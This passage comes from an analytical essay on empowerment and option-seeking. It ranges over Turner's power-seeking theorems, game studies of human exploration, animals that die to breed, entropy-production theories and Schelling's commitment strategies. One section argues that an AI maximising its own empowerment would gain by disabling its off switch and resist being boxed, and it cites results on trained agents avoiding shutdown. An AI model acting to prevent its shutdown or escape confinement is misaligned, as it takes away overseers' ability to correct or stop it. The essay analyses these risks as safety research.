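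Like empowerment, POWER has trouble with things an agent could do but doesn't know how to do. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say a reader has the power to win. They suggest measuring POWER by the best policy the agent knows. In their example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when it learns to reach three final states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five.

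### Agents with goals spend their options

An agent with a goal gains options and then gives them up to reach it. At the junction, it enters whichever final state has the highest reward, and its empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to zero. An empowerment maximiser stays at the junction for as long as it can, because it gives up options only to gain more later. An occupancy maximiser would keep moving, but it would also avoid the final states because nothing varies there.

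Wilson and colleagues' cheese-seeking agent also gained options in its maze and then gave them up. Watching an agent gain options therefore can't settle which explanation is right. The better test is whether it gives them up when it can get something in return.

An agent with a goal doesn't always collect options. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is best only one time in three. Similarly, a traveller might have to choose between going straight to a village with two inns and climbing a hill from which both that village and a third inn can be reached. A traveller who maximised options would always climb the hill because it offers more choice, but two times in three the best inn is in the village and the climb is a waste of time.

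### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent behaves optimally in a finite world it can see completely. Real agents rarely meet either condition, and the researchers say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also count every rearrangement of a goal equally, although designers try to choose good goals and some rearrangements are much more likely than others.

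Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent behave optimally. It shows that a similar tendency appears in many decision-making procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that training gives an agent one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. Under this and other simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

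Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can infer little from such theorems about what a trained agent will do. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Even an agent that pursues power may not want enough of it to disempower humanity. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could want it to save whales, for example.

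Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is the best choice for most goals. Designers could then make a dangerous agent harmless by offering it a vast number of trivial options. If a sensible agent would see that these states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it wants. This objection is strong, and it also applies to empowerment, which depends on which outcomes the designer treats as different.

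Thorstad's last objection concerns the swapped goals. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a person who would rather rob her. That such a person is possible doesn't mean a decent person was lucky not to become a robber, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad argues that training doesn't either. He is right that the theorem doesn't model training, but his confidence in training rests partly on the language model GPT-4o's answer of no when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. That answer is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when it had something to gain.

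*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems try to maximise the reward used to train them. A coding program might understand that seizing more computers would improve its chances of finishing a task and still only write the code, because that is what training shaped it to do. The paper calls it an open empirical question whether today's most capable systems treat shutdown as a loss.

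Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we cannot rank many choices by power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, a boat and a truck make different journeys possible, and neither gives more power for every purpose. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that a less powerful agent has.

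The theorem is still an answer to Wissner-Gross's claim that a drive to keep options open produces intelligence. Agents can gather options without any such drive, so the fact that intelligent agents do so isn't evidence that the drive produced their intelligence.

### Do people seek options when they explore?

Researchers can use games to test whether people seek empowerment when nobody gives them a task. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who together tried about 4.7 million combinations of elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make up to 720 different things. Only about one combination in 75 works.

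The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it could lead to. Clay and life make "human", which leads to 83 others, while space and life make "alien", which leads to only one. This measure is simpler than channel capacity but captures the same idea of gaining new possibilities.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment (regression coefficient 0.47, compared with 0.04 for simulated players who chose at random). Brändle and colleagues then compared each combination players tried with another they could have tried. Empowerment predicted their choices with a coefficient of 0.38, and a preference for elements they had used less often had a coefficient of 0.22.

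Much of the effect came from players avoiding combinations that don't work, since a failed combination has no empowerment. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures, the coefficient fell to 0.08, a small but statistically clear effect. Players also strongly tended to reuse elements they had just used.

In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a similar game with meaningful pictures and names, and another 98 played a version with the same underlying combinations but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment predicted choices in the meaningful game (coefficient 0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). People evidently used what they knew about the world to guess which elements would be useful. Players of the scrambled game may also have had a drive for empowerment, but they had no way to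 tell which elements would satisfy it.

None of these results separates Wissner-Gross's explanation from Turner's. A player who wants to complete the collection should prefer "human" to "alien" because having "human" lets them reach more of the collection. Players were also more likely to continue after finding empowering elements, but a collector would do the same, since there was more left to find. Brändle and colleagues accept that players may have set their own goals, and in the follow-up experiment they paid people for finding new elements.

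In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026; preprint 2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues studied a richer game with fewer people. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players could gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, but had no stated objective and saw no score. The researchers measured progress by how many "achievements", such as making a pickaxe, each player reached.

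Adults who made more progress had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, progress was associated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, perhaps because they tried many actions that did nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may matter more early on and control more later.

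These are correlations, and the way the researchers measured empowerment makes them hard to interpret. They estimated it from the results each player had seen and summed it over all states. A player who got further would discover more situations in which actions had distinct effects, and so would tend to have a higher empowerment score whatever the reason for exploring.

Lidayan and colleagues also trained artificial agents for a million steps each. Adults explored further than agents that sought entropy or information gain, while children did about as well as the information-seeking agents on every measure except how much of the map they covered. The researchers didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because computing it at this scale was too demanding, so the experiment can't show whether such an agent would have explored as far as adults did.

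The children's speech gives some support to the idea that goals come first. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often, such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements (a correlation of 0.80). Questions showed no such link. Ten children are too few to establish much, and a child who is doing well may simply have more goals to talk about. But the finding fits the idea that explorers set one goal after another and gain options by pursuing them.

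### Is empowerment an innate human drive?

People might also have evolved a drive for empowerment because it helped their ancestors. They would then want options for their own sake, even though the drive evolved because options were useful for other things. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the brain and AI, have argued over how much of human motivation such a drive could explain.

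Cannell thinks that infants learn mainly by trying to gain information, keep their options open and predict what they will sense. In his view, curiosity comes directly from the value of information. An infant learns that the positions of its limbs affect what happens next, and later that its parents' beliefs do too. It tries to control both, and Cannell thinks the desire for status grows out of this. He also explains fun as a consequence of seeking information and options. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and the instincts that support altruism.

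Byrnes treats status-seeking, fun and play as separate innate drives, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He accepts that these drives tend to increase a person's options, but doesn't think the brain calculates options to produce them. Fear of heights, for example, preserves people's options and helps them pass on their genes. Calling it an approximation to empowerment adds little to the simpler explanation that it stops them falling off cliffs.

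His main objection is that a baby cannot know which skills will empower it. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms and human babies don't, though flapping is useless to both at that age. Cannell replies that a baby only needs to estimate its options from what it knows so far. Bats and humans also have very different arms, so the same drive could produce different movements. This is a reasonable answer for movements with immediate effects, but a weaker one for practice that becomes useful only much later.

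Play-fighting is one such case, since it may make an animal a better fighter years later. Cannell describes a dog and a cat that invented a chasing game. The cat learned to avoid being pinned down, and he explains this as avoiding a loss of options. He concedes that the animals' restraint, such as the cat keeping its claws partly in, needs a further explanation. Byrnes points out that rats still play after losing their cortex, and that laughter and its animal equivalents are involuntary. This favours an innate drive to play, because an animal without a cortex is unlikely to be able to work out its future options.

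The evidence on status is less decisive. Byrnes argues that genes influence how much people care about status, which would be odd if everyone had simply learned that status is useful. Cannell answers that genes could instead change the balance between curiosity and the desire for options. Their views are closer than their theories suggest, since Cannell agreed that Byrnes's estimate of thousands of lines of code for a full description of human innate drives sounded reasonable. A general drive for options might still be one of those drives, but the case that it produces nearly all the others is weak.

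### What if an AI's own options were its final goal?

An AI that maximised its own empowerment would have a reason to prevent shutdown, whatever its designers wanted it for, because its empowerment would be zero once it was switched off. Turner's theorem allows for goals that an agent could best achieve by shutting down, but maximising empowerment is not one of them, since any situation in which the agent still has some control scores higher than being switched off.

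Even an off switch that nobody has used lowers the AI's empowerment. Suppose the AI can choose among N outcomes, but there is a probability p that an operator will switch it off before its choice takes effect. Its empowerment is then

𝔈 = (1 − p) × log₂ N

An AI with 1,024 possible outcomes and a 10% chance of being shut down has 9 bits of empowerment instead of 10, so it would gain 1 bit by disabling its off switch. With about a million outcomes, it would gain 2 bits. The incentive to disable the switch therefore grows as the AI becomes more capable. It would disappear if the shutdown lay beyond the AI's time horizon, or if the designer excluded shutdown from the calculation.

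In his 2013 interview with io9, Wissner-Gross similarly suggested that intelligence might emerge from the effort to control as many futures as possible. This reverses the usual picture, in which a machine first becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world. He also said that his theory predicts AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed", meaning confined so that they cannot affect the outside world.

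As an early example, he described a simulated agent on a pogo stick that "broke" the simulation by pushing up and down in a particular pattern. He compared this to an AI escaping from a box. The comparison is weak, because an agent can exploit an error in a physics program without representing an outside world to escape to. The example does show that a search for more futures will use whatever the program permits, including things its designers never intended.

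Wissner-Gross was nevertheless fairly optimistic. He told io9 that cooperation should emerge whenever it opens up more futures than competition. In *Engines Of Freedom*, he argues that freedom-seeking machines would understand human feelings because they would need our help, and that they would avoid destructive acts, which are hard to reverse and so reduce future freedom. But an irreversible act can increase the freedom of whoever does it, as when a machine permanently disables its off switch. A machine that no longer needed people's help would also have less reason to care what they felt. For safety, Wissner-Gross himself suggests designing machines to maximise humanity's freedom instead of their own.

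### Penalising empowerment

Designers could instead subtract a penalty for empowerment from an AI's task reward, so that it does its job without gaining more control than it needs. An AI asked to book a flight would then have a reason not to acquire the passwords to the airline's computers. But bits of control are a poor measure of possible harm. A switch that can cut off electricity to a million homes gives its owner just 1 bit, far less than a command that only prints back whatever the AI types, so the penalty would fall mostly on the harmless command.

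A penalty on empowerment can also reward an AI for destroying options. An AI that can either leave a vase intact or break it has 1 bit of empowerment over the vase, because it can choose between two outcomes. Once the vase is broken, the AI has no empowerment over it. Turner and colleagues expect agents with most goals to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because doing so would reduce their options. Under the penalty, that loss of options is a reason to break the vase.

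Designers could penalise only increases above the AI's starting level of empowerment. An AI that had not increased its control would then gain nothing by breaking the vase. But one that needed a new tool for its task could still break the vase to offset the control it gained from the tool.

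## Does maximising options conflict with reproduction?

Maximising options conflicts with reproduction whenever breeding kills an animal or takes away much of its freedom. Pacific salmon die after spawning, some male spiders flip themselves into their mates' jaws, and worker bees die defending a nest where they will never raise young of their own. An animal that cared only about keeping its options open would do none of these things, so these behaviours are a problem for the claim that option-seeking explains how organisms behave.

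### Why evolution might produce a drive for control

Klyubin and colleagues argued that an inner drive for control would guide animals through situations for which evolution has not prepared them, and would also speed up evolution by smoothing the "fitness landscape". This is an imaginary map where each point is a possible genetic design and its height is how well animals of that design reproduce. If a single wrong action can kill, a nearly right design may do no better than a hopeless one, so the landscape between them is flat and selection cannot favour the better design. Animals that move toward situations they can control should survive more of their mistakes, so that small improvements in design begin to increase reproduction.

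Salge and colleagues compare the drive for control to pain. A burned animal moves away because it feels pain, and this usually has the same result as working out how fire will affect its chances of having young. A drive for control would guide behaviour in a similar way across a much wider range of situations. It would also still work after changes to the body, such as losing a leg, because empowerment depends only on what an animal can do and sense.

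According to the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, organisms act as if they were maximising empowerment "in absence of specific goals". An animal with zero empowerment counts as dead here, so the hypothesis also predicts that animals will avoid dying.

Biologists distinguish two kinds of explanation for a behaviour. The proximate cause is the mechanism in the animal that produces it, such as hunger or curiosity. The ultimate cause is the reason that mechanism evolved. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) treats empowerment as a possible proximate cause and inclusive fitness as the ultimate one. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on its relatives' reproduction. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece about a quarter, so helping a sister raise two extra daughters passes on about as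 many genes as having one child.

A mechanism can spread because it helps on average, even if it reliably does harm in certain circumstances. A moth flying into a candle is therefore not evidence against the drives that usually keep moths alive. Animals that have adapted by giving up options are more serious counterexamples.

### Animals that give up their options to breed

Some animals breed once and then die, which biologists call semelparity. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026) estimate in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* that around 5,000 species do this, or about 0.5% of named animal species.

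One of the best-studied examples is the male antechinus, a small Australian marsupial. He mates at 11 months old, in a season of a few days, for 12 to 14 hours at a time. Rising testosterone sets off a surge of stress hormones that wrecks his immune system and breaks down his tissues, and he dies within three weeks. Females can live for two years and breed twice, so he gives up a possible second year. In return, he fertilises more eggs when several males' sperm compete inside each female. Males die however many mates they have had, and only castrated males survive, so simple exhaustion doesn't explain the deaths.

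These animals lose real options. According to *Senemorphism*, semelparous mammals can live several times as long if they never breed. After laying her eggs, a female octopus stops eating and guards them until they hatch. In some species she dies within days after they hatch. When researchers removed the optic glands of females that had bred, the females behaved normally again and lived longer.

Pacific salmon use up more than 70% of their energy reserves in breeding, while related species that breed repeatedly use less than 60%. The long journey upriver is so dangerous that a salmon which held something back would be unlikely to complete it a second time. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez credit Charnov and Schaffer with showing that such poor survival after breeding favours breeding once. In a simple version, young can breed the following season, each newborn survives to do so with probability c,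 and a parent that holds back survives to do so with probability p. The surviving parent is worth p breeding adults and each extra newborn is worth c, so dying pays when

extra young > p / c

If 1% of newborns and 50% of cautious parents survive, a parent must produce more than 50 extra young for dying to be worthwhile. If only 2% of cautious parents survive, more than two extra young are enough. The animal's options affect this calculation only through the chance that it will breed again.

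Maximising options conflicts with reproduction in the desert wood rats of Death Valley. Large females have more young, but in the hottest summers they overheat and die after raising their first litter. In models, a smaller female would survive to a second season, so an empowerment maximiser would stay small, but she would leave fewer young than a large one over the two seasons combined.

The male redback spider gives up his future options when he mates. After he begins to transfer sperm, he somersaults into the female's fangs and she starts to eat him. Males eaten this way can never mate with another female, but *Functional morphology of immature mating in a widow spider* explains that they mate for longer and father more of the female's young, partly because she becomes less likely to mate again.

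The somersault itself may help the male, with being eaten an unlucky side effect. Sentenská, Poy and colleagues (2025) tested this in a related species in *Alternative mating tactics in brown widow spiders*. They froze pairs in liquid nitrogen as they mated and scanned them with X-rays. The somersault did not let the male reach deeper into the female, which suggests that any advantage comes from the cannibalism. It is still unclear whether brown widow males gain anything from being eaten, so the redback is the safer example.

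Male spiders can also do well by surviving. Uhl, Zimmer and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting a moment of weakness*, studied an orb-web spider whose males sometimes mate with a female while she is moulting and can hardly move. In these matings 97% of the males survived, compared with 20% in ordinary ones, and males fathered a similar share of the young in both. Everything else is literally "equal" here, because the male keeps his options without losing paternity, whereas the redback would lose paternity by keeping his.

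Worker insects die defending young that are not their own. When a honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out of her body, and the sting releases an alarm scent. Some ant workers and termite soldiers burst, covering their attackers in sticky fluid. Workers typically have no young, as *Queens stay, workers leave* explains, and pass on their genes by helping the queen to reproduce. A worker who dies saving the nest loses all her options, but the nest holds the queen, the brood and the food stores.

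Queens do not behave this way. The honeybee queen has a smoother sting that she can use repeatedly, and nobody has seen a queen burst. Insects with a good chance of becoming breeders later also avoid dangerous jobs such as defence. Empowerment doesn't explain this difference well, because a worker loses all her control when she dies, just as a queen does. Inclusive fitness explains it easily, since the colony can replace a worker with little loss.

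Ordinary parental care is a milder case. An Antarctic sea star broods its young for months without eating, then needs two years to build up enough reserves to breed again. For birds, *Trade-offs in avian parental care* sets out the standard theory, in which extra care helps the present young but reduces the parent's chances of surviving and breeding later. The evidence for that cost is mixed. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, pooled studies of many bird species and did not find the expected loss of survival. Strong birds may both raise more young and live longer, which makes any cost hard to see. But care can reduce a parent's options without shortening its life, because a parent that has to keep returning to a nest can reach fewer places in a day.

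### A fish that maximises its own options

A toy model quantifies the conflict. A fish at sea can reach eight distinguishable places within its time horizon, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It can spawn once. Spawning kills it, reducing its own empowerment to zero, and leaves two surviving young that will have 3 bits each.

A fish that maximises its own empowerment stays at sea, where its empowerment is 3 bits, because spawning would kill it and reduce that to zero. It would value being able to spawn, since that lets it decide whether to have young, but it would never spawn. It would eventually be eaten without leaving descendants, so a population of such fish would last one generation. A fish following the maximum occupancy principle would have almost the same problem, since that principle also gives death a value of zero.

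A fish that adds the empowerment of its young to its own compares 3 bits with 2 × 3 = 6 bits, so it spawns. But it does so only because somebody put reproduction back into the goal by deciding that its young should count. Nothing in the definition of empowerment singles them out. If the sum covered every fish, a fish would have no more reason to spawn than to help another fish's eggs survive.

Eggs can't do anything, so the young add bits only if the horizon extends past hatching. If the fish weights each offspring by the half of its genes that the offspring carries, the sum becomes 2 × ½ × 3 = 3 bits and spawning only breaks even. This matches the genetics, because a parent that leaves two young has exactly replaced itself. But bits are still the wrong thing to add up, because a fish that maximises the sum would prefer one offspring with 7 bits to two with 3 bits each, whereas natural selection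 favours the two unless the extra control helps the single one to leave more young.

Researchers who want artificial agents to behave like relatives can build kinship into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent at every step for each living agent that shares its genetic material, in proportion to how closely their genetic codes match. This reward gives the agent a reason to reproduce and protect its kin without including any measure of options.

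### Specific goals, proxies and lineages

Salge and colleagues can reply that a spawning salmon is not a counterexample, because it has a specific goal and their hypothesis covers only animals without one. The octopus fits this reply quite well, since she returns to an ordinary life without the glands that control her decline. But the reply makes the hypothesis much narrower. Mating, feeding and escaping from predators are specific goals, which leaves mainly what an animal does when it is safe and well fed. Supporters also need a way to tell when a goal is active without looking at the behaviour the hypothesis is meant to explain. Otherwise, they can say that any animal that gives up options must have had a goal.

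A better reply is that empowerment is a proxy for fitness during the long period before breeding. Cannell, writing about people, estimates that reproduction lies about 100 billion neural clock cycles after birth, too far away for a brain to plan toward, whereas having more options is useful for almost all of that time. He concedes that organisms driven by empowerment alone would never mate, so he makes an exception for sexual attraction. This seems the most plausible version of the biological claim. A young salmon spends its time at sea growing and staying alive, and a drive for control might help it do both until another drive takes over.

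The proxy still doesn't fit well with animals that close off options before they breed. Mayflies live underwater for months or years, then become adults with no mouthparts or working gut, which leaves them a few days to mate. Males of some comb-footed spiders remove one of their two mating organs before they mature. Sterile workers never reach a breeding stage, so preparing for one can't explain their behaviour. In these species, animals give up later control as they develop, for the sake of their own reproduction or a relative's.

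One could also say that the agent is the lineage or the colony, and the individual is only a part of it. Biologists describe some insect colonies as "superorganisms". *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* calls the workers in them "somatic" support, comparable to the body's non-reproductive cells. On this view, a bee that dies stinging a bear is like a skin cell that dies protecting a hand. The colony keeps its options, so the bee's death doesn't conflict with empowerment.

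This works fairly well for a colony, which acts together and can respond to what its members sense. It works less well for a lineage of fish, because two young that have swum to different oceans share neither actions nor observations. Someone can still add their bits together, but no agent chooses the combined actions.

Selection doesn't maximise a lineage's total control either. Suppose one line of fish consists of two versatile individuals with 7 bits of control each, and another of five simple ones with 2 bits each. The first line has 14 bits and the second has 10, but if all the fish are equally likely to breed, the second will leave more descendants. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an animal that lives in total darkness and can make a flash that its own eyes can see. Selecting for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if they were useless. Natural selection would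 tend to remove both, since they use energy without increasing the number of young.

### Does life maximise entropy production?

A separate, physical version of the claim holds that living things exist to produce thermodynamic entropy. This is the entropy of heat and mixing, not the variety of an agent's future paths, although some researchers have hoped to connect the two. Salge and colleagues thought a forerunner of empowerment might follow from a "maximum entropy production principle", under which systems driven by a flow of energy settle into the state that produces entropy fastest. They added that attempts to derive this principle from basic physics had so far failed.

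Lineweaver (2025), in *Beyond the Second Law*, states the physical claim particularly boldly. The second law of thermodynamics requires total entropy to rise but does not specify how fast. Lineweaver proposes that the rate tends to rise too, and that evolution is part of this tendency. On this account, differences in temperature or chemistry give rise to structures that use them up, such as hurricanes and living things, so food "has produced us to eat it". If life has a purpose, it is to produce entropy. Lineweaver also accepts that no general principle yet covers systems far from equilibrium, which include every living thing.

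Living things use up free energy, the energy available to do work, but a forest fire uses it up much faster than the trees it burns. All organisms produce entropy, so that fact alone can't predict which of them will leave more descendants. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, which argues that maximum entropy production governs evolution, acknowledges that some organisms survive severe conditions with very little metabolic activity. A dormant spore, for example, produces almost no entropy but can outlive more active organisms nearby.

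As early as the 1920s, Alfred Lotka suggested that selection favours organisms that capture more energy, but he was reluctant to make this an absolute principle. The ecologist Howard Odum later tied the idea to energy that feeds back into capturing more energy. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* takes this to mean that selection favours "useful" energy capture, not dissipation alone.

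A recent model shows how entropy production can rise as a by-product of competition. De Gioia (2026), in *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production?*, considers strains of microbes in a tank, with nutrient flowing in and unused nutrient washing out. When evolution is slow compared with changes in the nutrient level, the rate of entropy production σ changes as

dσ/dt = ΔS × κ × (γ/α) × Var(φ)

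Here ΔS is the entropy produced per gram of nutrient eaten, κ is the rate at which unused nutrient washes out, γ is the growth obtained from each gram and α is how steeply uptake rises with the nutrient level. Var(φ) is the variance in uptake rates among the strains. None of these can be negative, so entropy production never falls. Strains that feed faster take over and leave less nutrient to wash out, so the microbes eat more of it in total. Entropy production stops rising when all the strains feed equally fast, and if faster feeding has other disadvantages, it stops below the physical maximum.

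De Gioia assumes that every strain produces about the same entropy per gram of nutrient consumed. If strains differ, selection can reduce entropy production. Suppose 100 grams of nutrient flow in each day. An efficient strain turns more of its food into new cells and leaves 5 grams uneaten, while a wasteful strain gives off more heat and leaves 10. The efficient strain wins because it can keep growing when the nutrient is too scarce for its rival. If it produces 1 unit of entropy per gram and the wasteful strain produces 1.2, the efficient strain produces 95 units a day, whereas the wasteful strain on its own would have produced 108.

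Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, looked for selection in a non-living system. They put silver particles in alcohol and applied a strong voltage, and the particles linked into chains that carried current and gave off heat. When the researchers connected two such samples in parallel, usually only one developed a conducting path. The first path to form lowered the voltage across both samples, leaving too little for a path to form in the other sample.

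The experiment also shows why a principle of this kind has to specify which system's entropy it means, as Han and colleagues say. For example, in a circuit with a 10-volt source and a fixed 1-ohm resistor, the silver path gives off 25 watts of heat when its resistance is 1 ohm, and the whole circuit gives off 50. When the path's resistance falls to 0.1 ohms, the circuit gives off 91 watts but the path only 8. The most successful structure therefore raises the circuit's total entropy production while producing less entropy itself.

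Han and colleagues list variation, competition, persistence and selection as the essential ingredients of evolution, and find all four in the silver. But they leave out inheritance. A silver path makes no copies of itself, so its success in one vial doesn't make similar paths more common in the next.

In *Falling Into Place* (2012), the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby argues that physical order can mean many things and that each kind needs its own standard. For organisms the standard is replication, so a part of the body counts as well ordered if it helps the whole organism copy itself. Random copying errors mostly damage this order, but badly ordered organisms leave fewer copies, so the damage tends to disappear. Errors that improve copying are rare, but they spread.

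Tooby compares organisms to hydroelectric dams, which use falling water to drive turbines. When oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, its entropy rises just as it would if the gas spread through a room, but the body's structure directs that spreading to where it helps the organism live and reproduce. A mutant that burns more fuel therefore has an advantage only if the extra energy leads to more surviving copies.

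## When does an agent do better by giving up options?

An agent can also do better by giving up options in cases that don't involve reproduction. Many options are worth having only because the agent will eventually use one of them, which means losing the rest. In a conflict, openly giving up a choice can change what an opponent does. In a game with a winner, the winning move may leave the player with fewer moves or end the game.

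### Options have to be used

A voucher for any one of 1,000 books gives its holder nearly 10 bits of empowerment over which book they will own. Spending the voucher removes those bits, so an empowerment maximiser with a short horizon would not spend it. A reader wants the choice to get a good book, and gains nothing until they choose. Marcus and Davis's objection that intelligent creatures often give up options on purpose applies to much of ordinary life. A hungry animal eats its food although it can't eat the same food later, and a painter who finishes a canvas can no longer paint something else on it.

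In his public talk, Wissner-Gross argued that a long-term drive for freedom already explains why agents pursue goals. People go through a tunnel because they can reach many places on the other side, and they lock money into an investment because they expect to be richer later. He thinks trying to win at chess works the same way, since a win can bring benefits outside the game.

An agent that maximises empowerment will give up options now for more options later if its horizon is the right length. Suppose it can reach 16 places from a room and only 4 from inside a tunnel. The room scores 4 bits and the tunnel 2, so the agent stays in the room. With a longer horizon, it might reach 32 places from the room and 64 from the tunnel, which opens onto a large hall. The tunnel now scores 6 bits and the room 5, so the agent goes in. With too long a horizon, the two would score the same, as all the cells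 of the 2005 maze did. An assistant that protected someone else's options with too short a horizon might keep that person out of the tunnel.

The agent also has to discover what lies at the other end. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a world similar to Minecraft that had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead. It could try only a random sample of about 15 million billion possible sequences, so it sometimes missed places that it could reach only by starting with very specific actions, as when crossing a bridge. If a crossing takes three particular actions at the start, only one random sequence in 1,728 begins that way. To address this, the researchers used a search that spends more of its samples on first steps that have already led to new states.

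Tunnels and investments eventually open more options than they close. Someone who locks away $1,000 for five years and gets back $2,000 has more choices in the sixth year, so a long horizon can explain why an agent would invest. But it can't explain why the agent would later spend the money on something that opens no further options, such as a holiday taken only for pleasure. An agent that counted only options would take the holiday only if it led to more of them, for example by improving its health. If its horizon extended past the book voucher's expiry date, it would use the voucher, but it would choose the book that opened the most options, perhaps a programming manual instead of the novel it would enjoy.

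### The power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten credited the book with first pointing out how important firm commitments are.

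In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and may not believe a refusal to pay more. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $16,001 would cost the buyer $21,001 in all, so they would rather walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

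The bet leaves the buyer able to offer any price, so counting the available actions would miss the commitment. In another version, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Schelling remarks that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and this agent, who has lost the freedom to pay more, gains the same advantage as the buyer who bet.

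The game of Chicken shows the advantage more exactly. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In each cell below, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose at the same moment, neither knows what the other will do. Suppose the second driver swerves with probability p. The first driver expects a payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from swerving and 4p from going straight. These are equal when p = 2/3. If both drivers swerve with this probability, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Each driver expects about 2.67, and they crash one time in nine.

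Now suppose the first driver throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the second driver. The second driver can swerve and get 2 or go straight and get 0, so they swerve, and the first driver gets 4. Brewminate (2025) credits this idea to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The economist John Kay compares it to Alexander the Great burning his boats.

The first driver now has one move instead of two, so their empowerment over the car's course has fallen from 1 bit to zero. The second driver still has both moves and 1 bit. The first driver wins despite having fewer options because of how the second responds to the missing wheel. If the second driver swerved half the time whatever they saw, the first driver's expected payoff would be 2.5 from swerving and 2 from going straight, so they would do better to keep the wheel.

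The commitment works only if the other driver sees it. If the first driver removes the wheel secretly, the other still swerves only two times in three. The first driver's expected payoff is then 4 × 2/3, or 2.67, which is no better than before, and the chance of a crash rises from one in nine to one in three.

Collins points out in *Strategic moves and commitment* that the commitment also has to be irreversible. A driver who suspects the other has a spare steering wheel under the seat may keep going straight. Schelling found a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller could offer the third party a little money to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refused. A buyer who made bets with many people would be harder to release.

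Finally, the driver has to commit first. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter and whose offers become binding when signed. If they sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, there is no sale. A bargainer who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can stop them from committing.

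Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight errors in observing the first move eliminate the advantage of moving first. Suppose that in Chicken the first driver commits to a course and the second sees it correctly 99 times in 100. If the second driver is sure that the first will swerve, they can dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error and go straight. The first driver then does best to swerve. The first driver may still win, but can no longer force the other to give way.

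van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on players never choosing at random. If they can, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, as long as the errors are small. An experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied how accurately second movers could see the first move, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell had predicted. These results make commitment more credible in practice, where observation is rarely perfect.

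### Games with a winner

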